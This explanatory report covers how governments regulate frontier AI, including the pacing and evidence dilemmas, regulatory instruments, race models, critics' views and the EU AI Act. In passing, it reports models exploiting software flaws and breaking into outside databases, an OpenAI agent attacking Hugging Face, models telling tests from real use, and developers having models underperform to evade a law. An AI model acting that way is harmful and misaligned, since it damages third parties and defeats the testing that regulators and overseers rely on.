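# Government Rules for Advanced AI: What Regulation Can and Cannot Do When Development Is Fast and Spread Across Countries

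## Advanced AI, government rules and the problem of pace

Government rules for advanced AI are the laws, agency orders and agreements through which states try to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. These harms include attacks on computer networks, help for people trying to make biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems that nobody can bring back under control. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts, found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, but judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. By November 2026 there was more evidence. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI law, described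 models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorisation.

### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text and code, answer scientific questions and, with suitable software, carry out tasks on a computer. "Frontier" has no fixed technical meaning, so each law needs its own test for which models it covers, often based on how much compute was used to train them.

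A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which set how strongly its simulated neurons act on one another. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

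Internal use means that a developer tests a model and uses it inside the company without offering it to anyone else. Release means making the model available to others, and it takes two main forms. With a closed model, users send requests to machines that the developer or a partner runs, so the developer can watch for misuse and can change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and change them. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover internal use, which is also the part of the business that outsiders know least about.

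Few firms work at this level. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, listed seven with a model above 144 points at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American, Google DeepMind is British and American, and Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese. France's Mistral scored about ten points below the group. The 144-point cutoff is arbitrary, and raising it to 146 would exclude all three Chinese firms, so it is fair to say that roughly four to seven firms were at this level then, nearly all of them in the United States and China. A ranking of them would not have lasted long, because five of the seven highest-scoring models had come out within a five-week period.

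### What "fast" and "diffuse" mean

The same index, which combines results from many tests into one number, can also be used to measure how fast AI is improving. The best score in Epoch AI's table was 109 in December 2021, 126 in December 2023 and 154 in December 2025, so it rose 17 points in the first two years and 28 in the next two. Epoch AI estimates that growth became almost twice as fast in about April 2024, around the time when developers turned to "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A point on the scale has no natural unit, but 20 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, from OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. If legislators had begun drafting a bill when the first model was released and taken fourteen months to pass it, the second would already have been on sale.

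However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. The index is good evidence that the technology being regulated changes quickly, but much weaker evidence about how quickly the danger grows.

People who call AI development "diffuse" may be referring to any of three facts, each of which undermines a different kind of legal control.

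One difficulty in regulating advanced AI is that its developers work under different governments. A California statute binds a laboratory in Hangzhou only if the laboratory wants to do business in California and the statute covers firms that do.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Users can remove the model's safeguards more easily than they could with a closed model, and can run the modified version where no one monitors it. A regulator can order the developer to withdraw the model, but that will not remove the copies people already have.

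Matching what the leaders have already done also keeps getting cheaper. Part of the reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This works even if the teacher's weights are secret, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a teacher to copy, so it spreads ability without advancing the frontier. The resulting lag can be short. In Epoch AI's table, the first model above 145 points was OpenAI's closed o3, in April 2025, and in July Alibaba published the weights of a model that scored 145. The gap of three months is only a rough figure, because the margins of error on both scores run to several points. Still, it suggests that a rule that restrains only the leading firms gains a limited amount of time.

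### Three problems of timing

Writers on technology policy have three names for the difficulty of regulating something that moves like this, and they often use them interchangeably.

The pacing problem is most closely associated with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. He described it to ASU News, in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His earlier chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), argues that technology is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock, agencies set in their ways and courts backed up. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none.

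In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland recounts one of Marchant's examples, about air pollution. The US Congress tied a set of legal requirements to a particular ozone standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically, and an update would make the original requirements absurd. Congress could have avoided this without predicting any invention, by taking account of a change it had itself ordered.

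Most of Marchant's remedies would make law easier to revise: faster rule-making, compulsory reviews, sunset clauses (which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it), and broad principles in place of detailed rules. Other chapters in the volume discuss the drawbacks of these remedies. Legislatures often renew an expiring law without re-examining it. Broad principles leave firms unsure what to do, and can gradually turn into the kind of detailed rules they replaced.

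The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a government can still steer it but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Askland calls this later stage "lock-in". Collingridge's answer was to keep technologies flexible and proceed in small steps, so that mistakes stay small and people can learn from them. That advice is hard to apply to open-weight models, because one kind of lock-in happens on the day of release, when hardly anyone has had a chance to observe the effects.

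The newest name for this problem, the "evidence dilemma", comes from the AI policy literature. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Evidence remains thin partly because developers have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Evidence of effects on society takes time to collect and assess, and the models change in the meantime. Ziosi and colleagues restated the dilemma in November 2026, after a year in which several hypothetical risks had turned into documented ones. This suggests that better evidence about current models does not remove the doubt about the next year's models.

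The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma seem to be distinct, although Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, has called the Collingridge dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem. If a parliament could pass any law overnight, the pacing problem would largely disappear. The Collingridge dilemma would remain, because the parliament still could not foresee the effects of a young technology, and an entrenched technology would still be hard to change. If officials instead knew exactly what each model could do but needed three years to write a rule, the evidence dilemma would disappear and the pacing problem would be as bad as ever. The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma are more alike, since both concern acting in ignorance. But Collingridge was describing the whole life of a technology, which becomes harder to control as its effects become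 better known. The evidence dilemma is a choice that recurs with each generation of models, and a government can make it easier by requiring firms to produce evidence.

### The instruments

Governments have eight main instruments to choose from, and most actual laws combine several.

- Disclosure: the developer must publish, or give to an authority, information about a model, its tests and its safeguards.
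- Incident reporting: the developer must tell an authority when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it.
- Audits: an outside party checks whether the developer does what the law, or its own written safety framework, requires.
- Prior approval: the developer may not release a model until an agency has agreed.
- Liability: people whom a model has harmed can claim damages from the developer, or from the business that put the model to use.
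- Control of inputs: the government restricts access to something that developers need, such as advanced chips.
- Voluntary commitments: firms promise to do certain things, with no legal penalty if they fail.
- Treaties: states accept obligations to one another about what they will do or allow.

These kinds of rules differ in how much officials need to know. Disclosure and incident reporting require the least knowledge, and Ziosi and colleagues defend California's law because it generates evidence that legislators can use to write later, perhaps stricter, rules. Prior approval requires the most, since someone has to decide whether each model's test results are good enough, and the tests have the weaknesses already described. Audits do not have to come with the power to block a model. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation that includes a regulator and the firms it oversees,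 the regulator can commission an audit but cannot block a model based on the results. The paper gives pre-release testing by government AI safety institutes as the real-world counterpart.

Voluntary commitments can be adopted quickly, so Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, prefers "soft law" (standards and promises that no court enforces) as a practical response to AI. Marchant makes a modest case for it, adapting Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for the others. Evidence is still needed on whether firms keep such promises when doing so is against their interests.

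### How to judge whether a rule works

Firms can obey a law without reducing the problem it was meant to solve. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long studied how to tell when this has happened. Coglianese (2015), in *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence*, distinguishes a regulator's traits from its actions and their results. Coglianese's longer report of the same year, *Listening, Learning, Leading*, treats action and result as parts of a causal chain. The regulator acts, firms change their behaviour, and the change reduces the harm, perhaps through several further steps, as when cleaner air leads to fewer cases of asthma. The chain breaks if the regulator has misunderstood the cause, or if firms find a way to comply while still contributing to the problem. Coglianese gives the example of airport identity checks, which make passengers feel safer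 but may do little for safety because would-be terrorists can get false papers.

For an AI rule this gives three questions. What did the government do? Did developers change their behaviour? Did the harm become less likely?

The public record usually shows how a rule affected government. Its effect on developers is harder to determine, because that requires knowing what they would have done without the rule. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such work was voluntary. These documents set out how the companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A later law requiring frameworks would not be the reason those twelve exist, but it could lead a company without one to adopt one, or change what a framework commits a company to do.

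The question about harm is the hardest to answer. Some of the harms are very large but rare, so several years without a catastrophe are roughly what one would expect whether or not a rule was working. More common harms can be counted, but counts from different places may not be comparable. Coglianese describes a review of pipeline safety in Alberta that gave up comparing the province's leaks with those elsewhere because each jurisdiction had its own requirements for which incidents companies must report. Reports of AI incidents will have the same problem unless governments agree on what counts as an incident.

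Regulation scholars disagree about how much proof to require that a rule worked. Malcolm Sparrow, whom Coglianese quotes, holds that agencies should not feel obliged to prove that they caused an improvement. Coglianese thinks that nobody can run a causal study of everything, so the practical question is which effects deserve one. With frontier AI, a change in firms' behaviour will often be the best evidence available, but it is evidence of a rule's benefit only if there is reason, apart from the rule itself, to think that the old behaviour made the harm more likely.

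## The argument that governments should write the rules

Economists have a standard reason for regulating an industry, which is that its firms make decisions whose costs fall largely on other people. They call such a cost a negative externality, and the textbook example is a factory that saves money by polluting a river. The argument for binding rules on frontier AI applies this reasoning to the firms that train the most capable models. It rests on four claims:

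- Advanced AI can seriously harm people outside the firm that builds it.
- Competition makes each firm take less care than all of them would prefer.
- Markets, reputation and lawsuits do not correct this.
- Government rules can correct it, at an acceptable cost.

The argument needs all four. A critic can agree that AI firms take too little care but think that a government would make matters worse, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would.

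*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an influential early version of this argument. Its 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper accepted that the models then on sale did not appear capable of severe harm, and based its case on what the next generation might do. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, that users find ways around a model's safeguards, and that abilities spread quickly to people regulators cannot reach. For example, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

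The paper concludes that rules should start while a firm is developing a model, because regulating only the hospitals and banks that later use it would come too late. It proposes safety standards, reporting to a regulator and some means of enforcement, which might go as far as requiring a licence to release a frontier model or even to develop one. A licence for development may be needed because thieves can steal a model before its release, and the developer may already be using it. The paper compares this to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them. It also says that licences suit only the riskiest activities, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 could have been excessive.

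### A race between two firms

An invented example shows how the four claims fit together. Two equal firms are racing to release a product, and the winner earns 100. If both take the same amount of care, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 50. If one is careful and the other hasty, the hasty firm wins. A hasty firm has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 1,000 of damage, of which it bears 50 and outsiders bear 950.

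The risk of an accident therefore lowers a hasty firm's expected payoff by 5, which is 10% of 50. If its rival is careful, a firm can expect 95 by being hasty and 50 by being careful. If its rival is hasty, it can expect 45 by being hasty and nothing by being careful. Each firm does better by being hasty whatever its rival does, so both are hasty and expect 45 each, although they would expect 50 each if both were careful.

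Now suppose the government fines a firm 600 for each accident. The fine adds 60 to the average cost of haste, so care becomes the better choice in both cases.

| What the firm does | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 50 | 0 |
| Hurries, with no fine | 95 | 45 |
| Hurries, with a fine of 600 per accident | 35 | −15 |

Any fine above 450 would work if the firm always had to pay it. A fine of 600 works only if the regulator catches more than three in four accidents. Taking care also saves the firm money only if an accident would cost it more than 500 in total, so a firm with less than 500 to lose will take the risk even under a regulator that catches every accident.

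The firms have much less at stake than everyone else. When both are hasty rather than careful, each loses 5, while outsiders lose 190. Firms might well welcome a rule that binds them all, but a rule they wrote for themselves could be far too weak for the public.

In the final case, the rival is in a country where the fine does not apply. Nothing has changed for the rival, so it stays hasty. The home firm still does better by taking care (0, against −15 for being hasty), so it does that and loses the race.

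### Harm from a "normal" technology

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had attacked Hugging Face, an AI development platform. The incident is evidence that models can harm third parties. The article also quotes warnings of far greater harm, including Bill Gates's remark that AI could drive events that cause a billion deaths. The argument for government rules is much more urgent if these forecasts are right.

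Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of such forecasts. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like earlier ones and argues that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make things much worse. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because businesses have to build products around it and reorganise their work. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan puts the timescale at decades.

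Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, though. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay by the same two authors from May 2026, accepts that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. It judges the risk of misuse by whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Its example is fuzzers, programs that bombard software with inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws at a superhuman rate for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool of defence because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. The essay also says that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet, and that AI might bring another such period. It names schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended.

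So they do not deny that AI can do serious harm, and the argument for regulation does not require AI to be abnormal. Anderljung and colleagues point out that governments license aircraft, medicines, power stations and banks, all of which are normal.

The two critics oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which they identify by three marks. It restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. By this test, an emergency order banning open-weight models would need a very strong case, and a statute requiring developers to report accidents would need only a modest one. The objection to burdening people who are not directly responsible is also stronger for misuse than for accidents. A developer can say that someone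 else did the harm if a criminal uses its model to break into a hospital, but not if the model breaks into another company during the developer's own tests.

### Whether competition makes firms careless

The claim about competition predates the current industry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that when the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, firms gain more from speed and invest less in care. It draws on a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes. In the model, each firm can give up some safety for a higher score, the firm with the highest score wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing, so these firms, unlike those in the example above, have a strong selfish reason to be careful. They still cut safety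 because each expects its rivals to do so.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race between three labs. Each lab chooses how much computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, but it takes account of only a third of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' stakes. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research spending, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe during that period would fall from 75% to about 4%.

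These numbers are illustrative, and the model cannot show that real labs race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the competition so that the model's labs would go at that speed. The model is more useful for comparing kinds of restraint. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would if the same rule bound everyone. If a rule makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline, but doesn't limit speed, the risk falls only to about 54%.

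Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which more than 300 people, playing in pairs, repeatedly chose "safe" or "unsafe" development. An unsafe move advanced the player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player went on to win or tie. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction, and players chose the unsafe option just as often at 90% as at 60%. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after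 an opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect.

The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. The game also had no outsiders whom the players could harm. If the result holds up, it weakens the case for fines as well as for competition, because the players hardly responded when recklessness became more dangerous to themselves.

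Cases of firms holding back are also easy to find. Keith reports that OpenAI delayed a new model in the autumn of 2026 over safety concerns. Such delays can be consistent with the argument, which is only that firms take less care than they would if their rivals had to match them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Some developers have also asked for a slowdown that would bind their competitors. Such requests are to be expected if the argument is right, but a market leader might also make them to protect its position.

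### Markets, reputation and lawsuits

Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that this is because established industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures, through regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure. Since regulation is one of these pressures, and pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated products, the example does not show that the ordinary penalties for selling a bad product would be enough for AI, as opponents of new rules might argue.

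US officials have argued for relying on existing law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Andrew Ferguson, wrote in September 2026 that AI firms are not exempt from existing laws, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The FTC has been investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and others broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices. President Trump and people close to the administration have pointed to such enforcement as a reason new rules are unnecessary, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause.

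This could work in the two-firm example. If courts made a hasty firm pay the full 1,000 for an accident, haste would cost it 100 on average and care would be more profitable, with no need for a new agency. But victims would have to find out which firm's model harmed them and prove it, and the firm would need enough money to pay. A company can pay for a data breach but not for a pandemic, so the prospect of a lawsuit does least to prevent the harms that most worry advocates of regulation. Leicht observes in *A Moving Target*, a 2025 essay on AI policy, that it is also hard to divide responsibility under existing liability law for what AI agents do on their own. Reputation has a similar weakness, because customers have less reason to leave a firm whose product harms strangers than one whose product fails them.

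Gan's model gives a further reason for doubt about liability, because a lab that bore all the danger it created would still want to beat its rivals. In the model, racing adds risk both because labs compete for a prize and because they don't bear all the danger, and liability could remove only the second cause. Each cause's share of the extra risk depends on which is removed first. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk to competition for the prize when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

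### Whether it is too early

Ferguson told lawmakers in 2025 that regulators should hold back because "by the time they even figure out what's going on, it will have changed", according to The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*. This uses the pacing problem as a reason for not making rules at all. The argument seems to prove too much, because if the technology will always have changed by the time officials understand it, they will be no better placed to regulate next year.

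Leicht makes a more careful case for delay. Legislators have to decide whether to regulate models, the products built on them or the firms that make them, and the right choice depends on technical facts that keep changing. Reasoning models do more of their computation when they answer a question, so training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Tracking chip purchases would not have revealed this change in advance, because the same chips serve many approaches. A comprehensive law might therefore be written for technology that is already outdated, and passing it would use up political support that legislators could need later.

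But Leicht does not want governments to wait until the harm shows up in statistics, because a small technical improvement could push models past a point where their effects suddenly become large. Leicht doubts that governments could solve this by passing a law now that takes effect only when models reach a certain score on an existing test, since a developer could have its model underperform to stay outside the law. Legislators would also get little credit for a law that did nothing for years.

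Leicht does support transparency rules, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and testing by outsiders. These make sense whatever the next technical approach turns out to be, and they help officials see what that approach is. Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar view in 2023, when they warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules and urged governments to invest first in standards and better tests. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger against detailed technical requirements than against disclosure rules. Leicht still considers disclosure too little, and thinks campaigners who describe AI as the most dangerous invention in history are unlikely to win over many politicians by asking only for reporting requirements.

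### Rules that protect the firms already in the market

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an exemption from competition law so that AI firms could discuss slowing down. Ferguson, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said such companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challenge. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, saw the proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established firms to shape the rules.

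Regulation can unintentionally favour large firms. If every developer must hire a compliance team at the same fixed cost, a firm with billions in revenue will hardly notice the expense, but a start-up may give up. Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap in expertise, because an agency that understands the technology less well than the firms do has to rely on what they tell it. The paper recommends hiring specialists, consulting a wide range of groups and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. It also suggests subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Several of its authors worked for companies that such rules might protect.

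Incumbents' support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad, since firms caught in a race would welcome a good one too, but it is a reason to check who bears the burden. A duty that applies only above a certain size or level of capability falls mostly on the leading firms, while a licence that every newcomer must obtain falls mostly on newcomers. Ferguson's remark was also aimed at rivals acting together. An agreement among rivals to slow down limits output, as a cartel does, whereas a statute that sets the same limit has gone through a legislature where their competitors and customers could object. Gomez objected to a small group of companies writing the rules, which leaves open the possibility that a government should.

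### Losing ground to China

In March 2026, FTC chairman Ferguson warned that the US economy would be in "serious trouble" if the country fell behind in AI (Vasant, 2026, *FTC chairman warns of 'serious trouble' if US doesn't dominate AI space*). The Trump administration has given the race with China as its reason for a largely hands-off policy. This objection concerns a rival that US law doesn't reach, and it is correct that such a rival would win in the two-firm example.

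The home country may still be better off with the fine. Without it, the home firm would have expected 45 from a race in which both firms were hasty. With it, the firm gets nothing but no longer imposes an average loss of 95 on outsiders. The country therefore gains if at least a little under half of that loss would have fallen on its own people. The foreign firm remains as dangerous as before. However, this calculation counts only the winner's profit as the benefit of winning. If a win is worth more than 200 to the country, for example because of its military value, the fine leaves the country worse off even if all of the harm would have fallen at home.

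Much therefore depends on the value of being first. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rival states can match the leading models within months. If so, being first is worth less than people say, and a rule that delays a firm by a few weeks sacrifices little. But part of the case for regulation would also be weaker, since firms have less reason to cut corners for a lead that will not last. A short lead would matter more if it could grow. In Gan's model, AI helps to build its successors, and the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. A lead of a few months might then be hard to close.

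The people who most fear AI do not always want to slow its development. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that because the technology is so powerful, the West must not slow work on its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. Waiting for a licence may delay a firm by months, while a firm that must publish its test results can keep training models as it writes them up.

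### Strengthening society's defences instead

Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the methods for building it are widely known. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the effort. They note that the US government once tried to control encryption software, and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and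 shopping.

They would rather put the effort into protecting likely targets. For computer networks, this means paying people who find and report flaws, and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and small businesses that cannot afford security staff. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. Unlike any rule for developers, these measures help against all attackers, whether or not AI was involved, and they work even if the dangerous model comes from abroad or is already on thousands of computers.

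However, resilience also needs governments to act, often by making rules for companies other than AI developers. Some companies that sell DNA, for example, may not screen their orders unless the law requires it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the United States has invested little in resilience so far. They blame a political system in which many bodies must cooperate and any of them can cause delay, and they suspect that restricting AI companies appeals to politicians partly because the executive can do it alone. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the resilience programme a government is likely to deliver, delays included, against the regulation it is likely to deliver.

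Governments can regulate developers and strengthen defenses at the same time. Anderljung and colleagues called for DNA screening as a complement to rules for developers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare, and they estimate that restrictions on access could give them at most a few months. That would be long enough to repair many of the flaws that a new model can find, but a hospital without security staff would gain nothing from the warning unless someone also paid for the repairs.

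## The EU AI Act: a broad law whose details are filled in later

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was written to avoid technical requirements that would soon go out of date as the technology changes. For general-purpose models, the statute sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. A Code of Practice, written later by experts, supplies most of the detail, and the European Commission (the EU's executive) can change some technical criteria without a new statute. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

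### A category added during the negotiations

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by purpose and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as assessing whether someone is likely to reoffend. It did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg noted in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify, because the same model can screen job applicants, write poems and find software flaws.

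OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were working on the text. According to Emborg, negotiators were still arguing in the last weeks over whether to cover the most capable models, and companies lobbied to keep them out. The deal of December 2023 covered them. The EU was lucky with the timing, because if ChatGPT had appeared two years later, legislators would have had to reopen a finished law.

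The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

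| Date | Step in the law | Prominent models of the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree to cover general-purpose models | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| August 2025 | Duties for these models begin | OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5, which came out that month |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties | Anthropic's Mythos, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face |

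The best score on Epoch AI's index rose at least as much in the sixteen months after the deal as in the two years before it. None of the duties applied during those sixteen months.

### Broad duties and a separate code

The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Certain open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

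Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the abilities of the most powerful models and can spread widely through the products that use them. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model normally comes under these rules if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

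The provider of such a model must notify the Commission. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four continuing duties: evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; monitor and report serious incidents; and keep the model secure. The statute leaves much open. For example, it requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art but names no tests.

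The Code of Practice is meant to fill this gap. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. The final version was due in May 2025, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, but the Commission published it on 10 July, which left companies three weeks to study it before their duties began.

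The Commission can also adopt "delegated acts", which change secondary parts of a statute without the full legislative procedure. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission can use them to update the criteria for which models count as posing systemic risk. This is much faster than passing a law, but elected politicians have a smaller role because they don't have to approve a delegated act, although Emborg notes that either the Parliament or the Council can stop one by objecting.

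The Code has the same drawback. Legislators left the details to others, and whoever writes the details decides part of what the law means. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that a late draft had made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

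Details left for later may not be ready when officials need them. Before August 2026, the European Commission spoke tentatively about its approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The AI Office was monitoring them, had invited bids for work on testing their safety, and would "consider developing strategies" if necessary. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face.

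### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission's online list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Epoch AI placed seven companies at the frontier at the end of 2025. The four Western ones have all accepted that chapter, but Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, saying in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

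A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in the statute. If its model poses systemic risk, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Article 55, as reproduced by DATUREX), which the European Commission assesses. For companies that sign, the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether they follow the Code. Those companies can therefore show compliance through a known set of practices, while Meta has to argue that its own practices are adequate.

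Even so, following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has obeyed the Act, so a signatory that follows all of it could still, in principle, be found to have broken the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, states directly that there is no such presumption and describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act. A presumption of compliance will come only with a European technical standard, and only for the duties that standard covers.

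This arrangement is close to the soft law that Marchant recommends, except that a statute backs it. A company that leaves the Code breaks no binding promise, but it must still comply with the Act as long as it stays in the EU market.

### Rules for companies outside Europe

The Act applies to foreign companies that supply models in the EU, wherever they trained them. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which gives officials someone to contact.

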